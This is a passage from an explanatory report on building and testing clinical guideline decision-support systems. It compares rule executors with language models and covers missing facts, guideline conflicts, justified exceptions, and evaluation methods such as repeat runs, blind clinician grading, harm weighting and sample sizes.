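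How the model passed on the facts mattered more. With the full system, the executor picked the same scenario as the clinician's plan for 67 per cent of patients. When it received a free-text summary and a stage guessed by the model, the figure fell to 24.7 per cent, although the rules had not changed. A product described as "rule-based" may therefore be no safer than a chatbot if a model supplies its input as free text.

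Lu and colleagues also tested whether better instructions could replace the rules. They gave a model and the executor identical facts, including the correct stage, and had each choose the scenario. The executor matched the reference for 79.9 per cent of patients. The model matched it for 38.3 per cent with only a list of scenarios, and for 59.5 per cent when it also had the guideline's entry conditions word for word. When they asked the model to reason step by step, it matched the reference for 58.3 per cent, and adding nine worked examples lowered this to 35.4 per cent.

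Most of the difference was in metastatic disease, where the choice depends on several conditions checked in order, such as whether the tumour has a treatable mutation and whether it has grown despite earlier treatment. For these patients, the best instructions reached 52.1 per cent, while the executor reached 86.8 per cent. For patients without metastases, the gap was about four points. The reference is also imperfect, because a keyword program worked out each scenario from the clinician's written plan.

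### Whether larger models change the result

Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Such models suit a hospital with modest hardware, but they are far weaker than the best available in 2026. Lu and colleagues used two of the strongest models to write the rules but did not test either as the decision-maker, which is the comparison a ministry would most want to see.

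The nearest substitute is Hao and colleagues' test of their own system, LCAgent. The model judges each of the three parts of the stage, rules combine them and select the treatment scenario, and the model writes the plan. They tested it with GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B on samples from the 1,000 cases. When GPT-5.2 worked from images of the English records, correct staging rose from 35.4 to 50 per cent, and the precision of its treatment recommendations, measured from record to plan, rose from 31.3 to 42.1 per cent. Precision improved in all 24 comparisons across the three models, both languages and both kinds of input.

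A second measure, which compares the model's reasoning with the clinicians', improved in all 12 Chinese comparisons and fell in 10 of the 12 English ones. For GPT-5.2 on the English images it dropped from 35.8 to 23.5. Hao and colleagues write that the gains were stronger in Chinese, which understates the decline in English. LCAgent also splits the task into steps and gives the model a selected part of the guideline, so the rules may not account for all the gains.

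The design doesn't work well with weak models. When Lu and colleagues ran LCAgent with Llama-3.1-8B on the full English task, drug precision was 19 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the same model without rules.

MEGA-CDP gives some idea of how well large models decide without rules. With the guideline supplied, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision in 75.4 per cent of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65.1 and GPT-5.4 in 63.1. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 60.9, so size helped surprisingly little. When the models had to ask for the patient's details themselves, the three large ones fell to 45.4, 28.7 and 23.7 per cent. These results aren't comparable with MedDEx's 96 per cent, because Chen and colleagues scored answers differently. Qwen3-8B gets 60.9 per cent on their measure and 83.2 on Lu and colleagues'.

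More reasoning did not reliably help the larger models either. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Both were right in 63 per cent of cases, but the reasoning version followed the guideline's sequence of steps less closely.

So rules probably still help the best models follow explicit guidelines, though this is unproven. The size of the benefit is unknown, and it may shrink with each new generation of models.

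### When the model should decide, and when it should not

Guidelines contain a lot that rules can't settle, such as the word "persistent", which NICE deliberately leaves open, and no rule can be written in advance for a patient whose combination of illnesses the committee never discussed. A language model can take in the whole record, including a note that the patient lives alone and can't get to the clinic twice a week. Guidelines also often permit several treatments. After surgery for stage III colon cancer, NCCN allows two drug combinations, FOLFOX and CAPOX, and the choice depends on the patient's other illnesses, tolerance of one of the drugs and preferred length of treatment. Questions of this kind make up 920 of the 1,586 guideline items in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

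Rules also take a lot of work to write, and a finished rule can fail because a drug has more than one name. *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* (2026) gives the example of a rule that searches for the antibiotic piperacillin-tazobactam and misses a patient whose doctor wrote "Zosyn", its American brand name.

The sepsis project used a language model only to match drug names, and used rules to judge whether the treatment complied. This division is sensible because much of the argument for letting a model decide only supports using it to read the text. Once the model has turned "Zosyn" into the standard name, it has no advantage over rules in checking whether the drug was on the list.

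The strongest reasons for using rules would remain even if a model scored equally well. Rules give repeatable advice, and the guideline owner can read a rule and correct it directly, whereas correcting a model's mistake means changing its instructions and testing again. A faulty rule harms every patient it applies to, but the error is easier to find because it is the same each time.

Rules also make individual errors easier to trace. One patient in the lung cancer set had already had a small tumour removed, with cancer in one lymph node and a mutation in the EGFR gene. The clinician prescribed osimertinib, a drug aimed at that mutation, for at least three years. MedAgents did not determine whether the patient was before or after surgery, and offered chemotherapy or any drug of the same class as osimertinib. LCAgent named the right drug but missed the affected lymph node. MedDEx recorded the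 operation, the node and the mutation, and reached the clinician's plan. Lu and colleagues picked this case to show their system at its best. When an answer is wrong, a reviewer could use the same kind of record to see whether the fault lay in the facts, the stage, the rule or the wording.

The rule executor should therefore make the decision when a guideline states its conditions. Where the guideline leaves room for judgement, the doctor should decide, and the model can help by finding the relevant notes and passages. Builders should look closely at any condition the model might fill in by itself, such as clinical suspicion in Turlapov's tree.

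The table applies this to the main kinds of recommendation. It leaves out panels of agents and models that answer from training, because the evidence so far gives no reason to prefer either for delivering official recommendations.

| Type of recommendation | Example | Suitable design | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit conditions and numbers | Urgent CT for people aged 60 and over with weight loss and a listed symptom | Rule executor, with the model listing patient facts | The facts against the record |
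| Many branches that depend on earlier results | Lung cancer treatment by stage, mutation and previous drugs | Rule executor that receives facts in fixed fields | The stage, which a doctor should confirm |
| Reference information | Blood tests on admission for acute kidney injury | Retrieval that prints the guideline's own lines | The edition, and exceptions in other passages |
| Deliberately vague conditions | A "persistent" symptom | Decision tree in which the doctor answers the vague question | That the model has not answered it first |
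| Several permitted options | FOLFOX or CAPOX after colon surgery | Rule executor that lists every option, for doctor and patient to choose | That no option is missing |
| Patients whom no single guideline covers | A heart attack in someone with failing kidneys | Retrieval from each guideline, with the doctor deciding | That the screen shows where the guidelines conflict |
| Guidelines nobody has encoded yet | A rare disease | The whole guideline in the model's input if it fits, otherwise retrieval, with quoted text | The quoted text against the source |

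## Applying the rules to a real patient

A rule executor has only the patient facts it receives, so a correct rule gives wrong advice when those facts are wrong or incomplete. Such facts caused most of the errors on Gupta and colleagues' test patients. In Lu and colleagues' tests, about seven in ten lung cancer patients were assigned the wrong stage because their reports were misread.

### When nobody recorded the fact

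NICE's pancreatic cancer guideline offers a specialised CT scan to people who have an abnormal pancreas but no jaundice (yellowing of the skin and eyes). In Gupta and colleagues' program, the second condition is `not have("jaundice")`, which holds whenever the program cannot find or work out that the patient has jaundice. It therefore holds both for a patient whom a doctor has examined and found free of jaundice and for one whom nobody has examined.

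Logicians call this the closed-world assumption, meaning that anything missing from the data is treated as false. It suits a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but medical records leave out a great deal. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their first test patient is a 63-year-old man with abdominal pain, diabetes and an abnormal pancreas. His description never mentions jaundice, yet both the program and the answer key offer the scan. Assuming he has no jaundice is fair in a short case written by an oncologist, who would probably have mentioned it. The same assumption is much less safe for a record whose latest entry is a phone call about a prescription.

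A program that defaults to "no jaundice" will leave out the instruction to scan before draining the bile duct. The mistake may look harmless here because NICE also offers the scan to people with obstructive jaundice and suspected pancreatic cancer.

The remedy is to let each fact be yes, no or unknown. For a patient with an abnormal pancreas, the rule then works as follows.

| Jaundice | Standard logic program | Program with three values |
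|---|---|---|
| Yes | This rule does not apply | This rule does not apply |
| No | Offer the scan | Offer the scan |
| Unknown | Offer the scan | Ask: "Does the patient have jaundice now?" |

The software combines these values with the standard Kleene truth tables, which *Negation in the Head of CP-logic Rules* (2013) applies to a different kind of logic program. "Yes and unknown" gives unknown, while "no and unknown" gives no. If the pancreas is normal, the rule can't apply and the software has no reason to ask about jaundice. Gupta and colleagues' notation can express all this, because it has a separate symbol, a minus sign, for a fact known to be false:

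```
offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :-
    have("pancreatic abnormalities"), -have("jaundice").

ask("jaundice") :-
    have("pancreatic abnormalities"),
    not have("jaundice"), not -have("jaundice").
```

The first rule now requires an explicit statement that the patient has no jaundice. The other rule produces a question when the facts do not show whether the patient has jaundice.

This strictness causes problems because doctors seldom write down everything a patient doesn't have. *Enhancing Automated Decision Support across Medical and Oral Health Domains* (2014) describes a system that treated unrecorded facts as unknown, so it could not list the diabetic patients without gum disease unless each record stated that the patient didn't have it. *Improving Adherence to Heart Failure Management Guidelines via Abductive Reasoning* (2017) describes the closed-world approach, which treats unrecorded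 facts as false, as an advantage because the program can still reason from an incomplete record. A reasonable compromise is for the clinicians who review each rule to decide which facts may default to "no". A rare inherited disease might qualify, but pregnancy, allergies and jaundice should not.

### When the system should ask

The software should ask the doctor about an unknown fact only if the answer could change the advice, because asking about every one would exhaust the doctor. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) gives an exact test for this. Its example is CHADS₂, a score for the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over each add one point, and an earlier stroke adds two. The decision depends on whether the total reaches a threshold, θ, which is 2 here.

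Suppose some items are missing. Giving each its lowest possible value produces a minimum total, S_min, and giving each its highest produces a maximum, S_max. The decision is already settled if

S_min ≥ θ or S_max < θ

An 80-year-old with heart failure has at least 2 points, so the software doesn't need to ask any questions. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are missing, could have from 1 to 4 points, so the software has to ask.

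The same test works for rules. The software runs them with the missing fact set to yes, then to no, and requests the fact only if the advice differs. Ten missing yes/no facts give 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. A 67-year-old with weight loss and back pain already qualifies under the urgent CT rule, so the six other features can't change the result.

Language models are less reliable than ordinary software at judging whether the known facts are enough to reach a conclusion. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tested recent models on clinical scores that they could explain correctly. When facts were missing, the models sometimes reached a conclusion too early and sometimes declined to answer even though the available facts were enough. Ordinary software should therefore decide when to ask for a missing fact, though a model can word the question. If the answer isn't available,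 as often happens in an emergency, the screen can show the advice for each possible answer.

### Finding the facts in the record

Age, laboratory results and prescriptions usually have their own fields in the record, so software can read them directly. Symptoms are more often in the doctor's notes, along with most statements that something is absent. A language model can turn these notes into patient facts, but it has to recognise more than the name of a disease. The table uses invented notes about a patient to whom the pancreatic cancer rules may apply.

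| Fault | The note | Wrong patient fact | Where FHIR keeps the distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Denies weight loss" | Has weight loss | A condition marked "refuted" |
| Date | "Jaundice in 2019, cleared after stone removal" | Has jaundice now | A condition marked "resolved", with an end date |
| Unit | "HbA1c 7.5" | 7.5 mmol/mol, when the doctor meant 7.5 per cent, or about 58 mmol/mol | A unit stored beside the number |
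| Old diagnosis | "Diabetic since 2009" | New-onset diabetes | The date of onset |
| Another person | "Mother had pancreatic cancer" | Has pancreatic cancer | A separate record type for family history |

FHIR gives each kind of information a standard structure, so the same query for recent blood results can work in different hospitals. A companion set of specifications, SMART on FHIR, lets an outside application log in securely and fetch a patient's data from any server that supports them.

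Neither standard fills in what clinicians left out. If a search for jaundice returns nothing, the executor should store "unknown", because an empty result means only that nobody entered a matching code. Each fact also needs a date, and the rule needs a limit on how old the fact may be, because a negative pregnancy test from March is no basis for a prescription in November. When a coded field and a note conflict, the software should show the doctor both entries.

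### How often extraction goes wrong

Error rates vary by task. Results can be excellent on narrow tasks. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) cites a method that reached an F1 score above 0.97 on pathology reports about kidney tumours. Small models did far worse at lung cancer staging, which required them to combine several findings from a long record.

Murin's study measured how much the answers change with the instructions and the model. He had a small and a large version of GPT-5.4 read American hospital discharge summaries and mark 17 items, such as social circumstances and discharge plans, as "yes", "no" or "not documented". He gave each version three sets of instructions that requested the same information in different words. On 1,500 summaries, the typical agreement between answers under different instructions, measured by kappa, was 0.69 for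 the small version and 0.68 for the large one.

Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". The models were fairly consistent about what the notes mentioned, but often disagreed over whether a note ruled something out or didn't mention it. A three-valued rule depends on that distinction, and the larger model was no better at making it overall. In one group of disagreements, a questionnaire-style prompt produced "no" for cognitive impairment where the other two prompts produced "not documented".

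Changing the model had a larger effect on a harder task, choosing the main reason for admission from 47 categories. The two models chose different reasons for nearly half the patients, while rewording the instructions changed the choice for about one in eight. Murin had no human answers to compare these with, so the figures show how often the answers differed but not which were right.

A simple safeguard is to accept a model's "no" only when it quotes the words in the patient's note that rule the condition out. Ordinary software can check that the quote appears in the note, and can store "unknown" if the model gives no quote. A person still has to check that the quote does rule the condition out, at least for facts that decide a treatment.

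### A system that reads the record through FHIR

Kabak, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues (2026) combined FHIR data with retrieval in *FHIR-RAG-MEDS* to avoid encoding guidelines by hand. In their earlier projects, they had often spent three to six months analysing the guidelines and another three to six months building and testing the software.

When a doctor asks about a patient, the system fetches the patient's recent diagnoses, drugs and observations. Llama-3.1-8B briefly summarizes these. A summary might describe an 85-year-old woman with high blood pressure, cognitive impairment and a history of injurious falls. The software finds the four guideline passages closest to the question and summary, and the same model writes an answer from them.

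The summary loses much of what FHIR provides, because the model can drop a date or a unit. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the rules selected the right treatment scenario far less often when they received free text instead of fixed fields.

Doctors wrote 70 questions and answers about dementia, chronic lung disease, high blood pressure and age-related muscle loss. Three geriatricians, who were co-authors, rated the system's answers out of 5. Average ratings ranged from 3.67 for dementia to 4.45 for high blood pressure, and 12 per cent of answers lacked specific advice that a doctor could act on. An automatic grader scored the system higher than four language models that answered without the guideline text.

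These results support giving the model the guideline, but they provide little evidence on whether the patient data helped. Kabak and colleagues used no real patients and did not compare answers with and without the FHIR record. The doctors' averages for three of the four topics also match the automatic grader's to two decimal places, which would be an odd coincidence for separate measurements. The preprint does not explain the match. Kabak and colleagues have since published the work in the journal *AI*.

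### When two guidelines conflict

Even complete and accurate facts can lead to contradictory advice if the patient has several diseases. For example, an invented 74-year-old has type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease, with an eGFR (a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood) of 38. One rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a diabetes drug that also protects the kidneys, for patients with both diseases and an eGFR of 30 to 45. But she has also felt faint for a week because of low blood pressure, and another rule advises against the drug in patients with that problem.

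*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) describes a system for finding conflicting recommendations before they affect a patient. A language model translates the recommendations into rules, and a logic program called Z3 checks pairs of rules for a possible patient who meets the conditions of both but would get opposing advice. Xie and Du corrected the translated rules by hand before checking 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors for conflicts.

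| How the rules overlap | Example | Pairs found | Who should settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cover the same patients | Continue or stop an SGLT2 inhibitor during dialysis | 37 | The guideline owners |
| One covers a subgroup of the other's patients | Avoid metformin below an eGFR of 45; never use it below 30 | 115 | Usually software, by applying the more specific rule |
| They overlap only in patients who meet both sets of conditions | Protect the kidneys, or avoid lowering blood pressure further | 2,442 | The doctor, with the patient |

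The last figure counts conflicting pairs of rules, so doctors don't necessarily face 2,442 separate dilemmas. If 50 rules recommended a drug and 49 advised against it, they could form 2,450 pairs, many of them about the same clinical problem.

Xie and Du compared their system with language models on 226 pairs of rules, leaving the translation errors in. Their system's F1 score for finding conflicts was 0.861. GPT-5 scored highest of the models working without the solver, at 0.298. Its score was low because it found fewer than one in five of the conflicts, although it was usually right when it reported one.

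The size of this gap is uncertain. The test pairs came from the system's own output, which experts then corrected, so they probably left out conflicts the system had never proposed. Only 20 of the 97 conflicts in the test were of the kind that occurs in patients who meet both sets of conditions, although that kind made up 94 per cent of the conflicts in the guidelines. (The abstract gives 90.6 per cent, which doesn't match the published counts.) GPT-5 is also more than a year old.

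The translated rules need checking too. An expert found about 80 per cent of 565 rules fully correct. Over half the errors came from lost context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes" became a rule for all patients. A rule that is too broad produces false conflicts.

Despite its title, the paper describes a way to detect conflicts but leaves people to resolve them. The established way to do that is for experts to agree on the answer in advance. Canada's C-CHANGE programme does this for heart disease guidelines, and the European project behind FHIR-RAG-MEDS had clinicians merge several guidelines into one for older patients with dementia and other illnesses. This is slow, and no committee can foresee every combination of illnesses.

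When nobody has settled a conflict, the screen should show both recommendations and the reason for each. For the 74-year-old, the warning should put the SGLT2 inhibitor recommendation on hold until a doctor decides. The doctor might review her other blood pressure drugs and reconsider the inhibitor once she has recovered. If the system deleted the recommendation, she might never get the kidney protection.

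A missing fact can hide a conflict. If her faintness is recorded only in a nurse's note, a closed-world program that doesn't find it would recommend the drug without a warning. Guidelines also have gaps. Xie and Du note that heart failure guidelines include a beta-blocker in the standard combination of drugs, while kidney guidelines don't expressly require one. Software shouldn't report this as a conflict, because leaving a drug out is not advice against it.

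### When not following the guideline is good care

Sometimes the facts are right, the rule is right and no other guideline disagrees, but the patient still shouldn't have the treatment, doesn't want it or can't get it. The system has to distinguish these reasons because each affects the recommendation differently.

| Reason | Effect on the recommendation | What to store | When to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
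| Frailty | The treatment may do more harm than good | The doctor's judgement and the alternative chosen | At the next review, or if the patient's health changes |
| Pregnancy | The drug may be unsafe, so the rule needs an exception | Pregnancy as a dated patient fact | After the birth, taking account of breastfeeding |
| Patient refusal | It still applies, but the patient has decided | What the doctor offered, the refusal and any reason given | When the patient wishes, or when the options change |
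| Drug unavailable | It still applies, but the hospital can't carry it out | The shortage and the substitute | When supplies return |

Where a guideline mentions pregnancy, the rule should include it. A doctor usually needs to assess frailty, because a list of diagnoses doesn't show how well a patient is coping. When a patient refuses a treatment, the system should stop repeating the prompt at every visit without permanently ruling the treatment out. One hospital-level entry for a shortage should cover every patient it affects.

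Suppose a rule recommends a drug for 100 patients and 70 take it. Of the other 30, ten are too frail to benefit, four are pregnant, eight have refused, three can't get the drug because of a shortage, and five have no recorded reason. A simple adherence score of 70 per cent would count all 30 as failures, but the hospital has only three patients to supply and five records to investigate. Some of those five may have had a good reason that nobody wrote down. *Improving Adherence to Heart Failure Management Guidelines via Abductive Reasoning* describes an earlier method of checking treatment. When care seems to break a guideline, the method looks for missing findings as one possible explanation.

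The 70 who take the drug need attention too. If six of them have become too frail to benefit, the score still counts them as successes. A hospital that pushed for 100 per cent would keep treating those six and would pressure the eight who refused.

Leaving justified exceptions out of the score creates a different risk, because a clinic could improve its result by recording more of them. England's payment scheme for family doctors gives practices the same incentive by letting them exclude patients for reasons such as unsuitability or informed refusal. Hospitals should therefore publish the number of exceptions, broken down by reason, beside the adherence score, and have clinicians review a sample. If a clinic records an unusually high number of patients as "frail", its patients may be older, or its doctors may be using the label to dismiss the prompt quickly.

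## Testing the system before clinical use

A hospital should test the exact combination of encoded guideline, language model, instructions and software that its doctors will use. A fixed, numbered combination is called a release. If the supplier changes the model during testing, the earlier results are from a different release. The hospital should also write down its pass marks before it sees any results, because a team that has spent a year building a system will be tempted to lower them afterwards.

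The cheapest tests should come first. There is no point in paying specialists to grade advice from a rule that fails at age 60.

### Rules, limits and missing facts

Each rule needs at least one test patient who should trigger it and one who almost meets its conditions but shouldn't trigger it. Gupta and colleagues used 20 patients, which left about a third of the pancreatic cancer rules untested. Software can list the untested rules from the rule executor's log.

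The tests should include cases on both sides of each limit, including limits that depend on a second fact, such as the patient's age. In Turlapov's heart attack tree, a reading of 0.22 millivolts in leads V2 and V3 counts as ST elevation in a man of 40 but not in a man of 39, so the tests should include both patients.

Someone who did not write the rules should work out the expected answers from the published guideline. CPGPrompt's test patients came from the same trees the system used, and the MEGA-CDP test has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues inspected cases from 500 MEGA-CDP guidelines and found problems in fewer than 1 per cent. But they mainly checked whether the tree, the pathway and the case were consistent with one another, which could miss a misreading of the guideline shared by all three.

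Testers should then try the system on incomplete and contradictory data. They can delete one fact at a time from a complete case and check that the system requests the missing fact only when the answer could change the advice. They can also add contradictions, such as a coded entry of "not pregnant" alongside a midwife's note from last week. The system passes if it shows the doctor both entries instead of silently picking one.

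### Running the same patient again

A rule executor always gives the same output for the same input, but the model that supplies its patient facts may not. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 tasks from MedAgentBench five times each with identical inputs. MedAgentBench is a simulated record system in which a model can order tests and drugs. They compared the orders across runs, whereas most benchmarks record only a pass or a fail.

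With its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed an order in at least one of five runs on 43 tasks. The orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26, the model placed an order in some runs but not others, and in 28 it changed a coded value, a dose or the substance to be measured. The benchmark's score did not show much of this variation, because all five runs received the same failing mark in 22 of the 43 tasks.

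Lowering the temperature to 0.05 reduced the problem, but orders still differed in 11 of 21 tasks. The other model, Qwen3-4B, never changed the clinical content of an order at either setting, though it sometimes sent orders to the wrong part of the record system. Both models are small and compressed, and Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim that their rates apply to other models. Setting the temperature to zero made the models' output exactly repeatable on the team's equipment, but that isn't guaranteed elsewhere. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) found marked differences in repeatability between three models at zero.

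Average scores also vary by chance. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests whether models support clinical claims with word-for-word quotes, GPT-5.4 scored 75.6, 81.3 and 78.5 in three identical rounds. A hospital that tested each product only once could easily choose the worse of two similar ones.

Doctors are inconsistent too. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' ratings varied much less than physicians', especially when the scenario allowed only a short visit. This consistency is a fair argument for using models, although a model can be consistently wrong.

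Five runs will reliably catch only frequent faults. If a model omits an urgent referral in one run out of ten, there is a 59 per cent chance that all five runs will include the referral (0.9⁵ = 0.59). It takes 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

### Blind grading by clinicians

Clinicians can now grade the finished advice without knowing whether the system or a doctor wrote it. The hospital asks some of its own doctors to answer the same cases, puts all the answers into one format and removes anything that identifies the source. This prevents graders from grading the system's answers more harshly or leniently because a machine wrote them, and the doctors' answers give the hospital a standard for comparison. At least two clinicians should grade each answer separately, with a third to settle disagreements.

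Graders should record whether each answer agrees with the guideline and how much harm it could do if a doctor followed it and did nothing else. Published benchmarks have usually measured only one of these.

### How well models follow guidelines from memory

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces CPGBench, a test built from 3,418 guidelines. The researchers collected 6,115 documents from health departments, medical societies and guideline platforms, used GPT-4o to discard weaker ones such as consensus statements, and kept those published from 2015 to August 2025. The guidelines come from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. GPT-4o extracted 32,155 recommendations, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a doctor-patient conversation around each one.

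The test is meant to separate knowing a recommendation from applying it. In the recognition task, the model reads the whole conversation and must identify the recommendation and name the guideline. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the doctor gives the recommendation, and the model writes the next reply. GPT-4o then judges whether that reply contains the recommendation.

| Model | Recognised the recommendation (%) | Named the guideline (%) | Applied it (%) | Applied it, safety-critical cases (%) |
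|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 29.7 | 63.2 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 13.2 | 50.0 | 48.7 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1 | 4.8 | 49.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8 | 8.0 | 45.9 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 7.9 | 41.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 4.2 | 37.3 | 32.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 77.3 | 3.6 | 29.5 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.4 | 5.3 | 21.8 | 16.7 |

All eight models scored lower on the 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause death or severe harm within hours or days. The models date from April 2024 to August 2025, so newer ones may well score higher.

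The test doesn't quite show the gap between knowing and doing that Tan and colleagues infer from the results. In the recognition task, the model reads a conversation that already contains the recommendation, so it can find the recommendation without having known it before. The adherence task is also strict, because the model gets a single reply, isn't told to follow a guideline, and fails if it sensibly asks the patient another question first. Tan and colleagues excluded guidelines marked as archived but kept those with no stated status, some of which may be out of date, so a model could lose a mark for giving newer advice.

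CPGBench tested models without giving them the guideline text, so it is better evidence against using a plain chatbot than against using a system with retrieval or rules. Chen and colleagues did give the text to 16 models, including three from 2026, and also compared each model's steps with the guideline's. GPT-5.4 followed the steps most closely, but ten other models reached the right decision more often. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a correct decision after skipping some steps and reversing the order of others. Where the order of care affects safety, as when a kidney test should come before a drug, graders need to check the steps as well as the answer.

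The guideline may also have been in the model's training data, which makes it hard to tell whether the system is using the text the hospital supplied. Even guidelines published after a model's release can repeat recommendations from earlier editions, as Tan and colleagues found when they examined 20 cases in which GPT-4o followed such guidelines. The best test cases therefore use recommendations that have changed. Testers can also alter a copy of the guideline, for example by raising the age for the urgent CT scan from 60 to 63. If the system still prompts for the scan for a 61-year-old, it isn't following the supplied text.

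### Harmful advice and harmful omissions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured potential harm instead of agreement, and later added results for 2026 models. They adapted 100 cases from questions that family doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The cases had 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists in the field, rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or above counts as a harmful omission, and recommending one rated 3 or below counts as harmful advice.

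One patient with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion of the drug nivolumab and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving the next dose more slowly and with extra medication.

Across 20 language models and four medical search tools that use retrieval, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 per cent. Omissions made up more than 80 per cent of severe errors. The four retrieval tools had the lowest error rates. Giving no advice would have carried potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, a higher share than for any model or tool tested.

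These percentages do not predict how many real patients would be hurt. Wu and colleagues chose cases hard enough that a doctor would consult a specialist, and their automatic grader counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Even so, *IatroBench* (2026), a separate test of six models, also scored every model higher, on average, for harmful omission than for harmful advice.

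To spot omissions reliably, graders need a list of what the system should have recommended for each patient.

### Why average accuracy misleads

A model's answer can match a guideline on most points and still include a dangerous suggestion. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports a study in 16 Kenyan clinics in which a language model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99 per cent of cases. Yet 7.8 per cent of consultations included actively harmful recommendations, most often for an inappropriate medicine. Follow-up found no patient who had been harmed as a result.

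Averages also count a missing leaflet and a missing cancer referral equally. Wu and colleagues instead weight mild, moderate and severe errors in the ratio 1:8:24. Suppose that in 1,000 cases system A makes 50 mild errors, while system B makes six mild errors and four severe ones. B is more accurate, at 99 per cent against 95, but its weighted error total is 102, compared with 50 for A.

Weighting one severe error the same as 24 mild ones is partly arbitrary. Wu and colleagues chose this ratio because the ranking of models stayed stable when they varied the weights around it. They did not ask clinicians whether one severe error was as bad as 24 mild ones. A hospital should have its own clinicians set the weights before testing. It also needs a separate limit for severe errors, because a release that adds one severe error and removes 24 mild ones would have the same weighted total as before.

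### When a model does the grading

Clinicians' time is expensive, so developers often have another language model grade the answers. This can work for narrow tasks. Wu and colleagues' grader only had to match each answer to a list of actions that physicians had already rated, which is easier than deciding from scratch whether advice is dangerous. On 1,410 of these judgements, the grader's agreement with physicians (kappa 0.80) was similar to the physicians' agreement with one another (0.78).

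Evaluators should check which answers an agreement figure covers. Tan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.70 between GPT-4o and human graders on adherence, but they calculated it only from answers that the humans had marked fully right or fully wrong. This excluded the partly right answers, which made up about 44 per cent of the total. GPT-4o passed one such answer that mentioned "immunotherapy" when the guideline recommended a particular immunotherapy drug.

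A model used as a judge may also score its own answers too highly. GPT-4o was both judge and candidate in CPGBench. In *IatroBench*, Claude Opus graded the answers and had the lowest omission score of the six models. That score may be accurate, but readers can't be sure without human grading. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes a jury of several models, which reduces dependence on any one of them but offers little protection against mistakes they all make.

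*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends publishing the judge's model, instructions, validation data and common errors. A hospital could reasonably use a model to sort the answers, provided clinicians grade every answer it flags and a random sample of those it passes. The final decision on severe errors should rest on clinicians' grades.

### How many cases are enough

A test with no severe errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

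(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the hospital tests the system on 300 cases and finds no severe errors, it can rule out only severe error rates above about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. To rule out rates above 0.1 per cent, it needs 3,000 cases without a severe error. If the system advises on 50,000 patients a year, a rate of 0.1 per cent still means 50 severe errors a year.

Requiring a test with no severe errors can also fail a system that meets the 0.1 per cent limit. A system that makes one severe error in 5,000 cases is well within that limit, but has a 45 per cent chance of making at least one in a test of 3,000. A hospital could instead allow one severe error and test about 4,750 cases, which gives the same upper limit, but it has to choose this before testing starts.

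The formula works only if the cases are independent, and ten versions of one patient are not ten patients. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each of their 100 cases by changing details that should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on these, so such variants are worth including. But results within each group of 11 were strongly correlated, at 0.5 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 means that all the versions pass or fail together. The usual correction is:

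effective number of cases = total ÷ (1 + (versions per case − 1) × correlation)

The 1,100 items are therefore equivalent to only about 116 to 183 independent cases. If the system made no severe errors on any of the items, that would rule out severe error rates above roughly 2 per cent, whereas the uncorrected formula would put the limit at 0.3 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to each group of patients. If 300 test cases produce no severe errors but only 12 involve pregnant women, the severe error rate for pregnant women could still be as high as 22 per cent. Each language also needs its own sample. CPGBench covers only English, German and Chinese. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that several models retrieved facts from Finnish records accurately but still made clinically significant errors. A ministry whose doctors write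 in two languages should test the system on real notes in both, because translated notes may lack local abbreviations.

### A silent run on real records

In a silent run, the system receives current patients' records and stores its advice where the treating doctors can't see it. Reviewers later compare the advice with the guideline and with what the doctors did. This tests the system on real spelling mistakes, missing results and unusual patients without affecting anyone's care.

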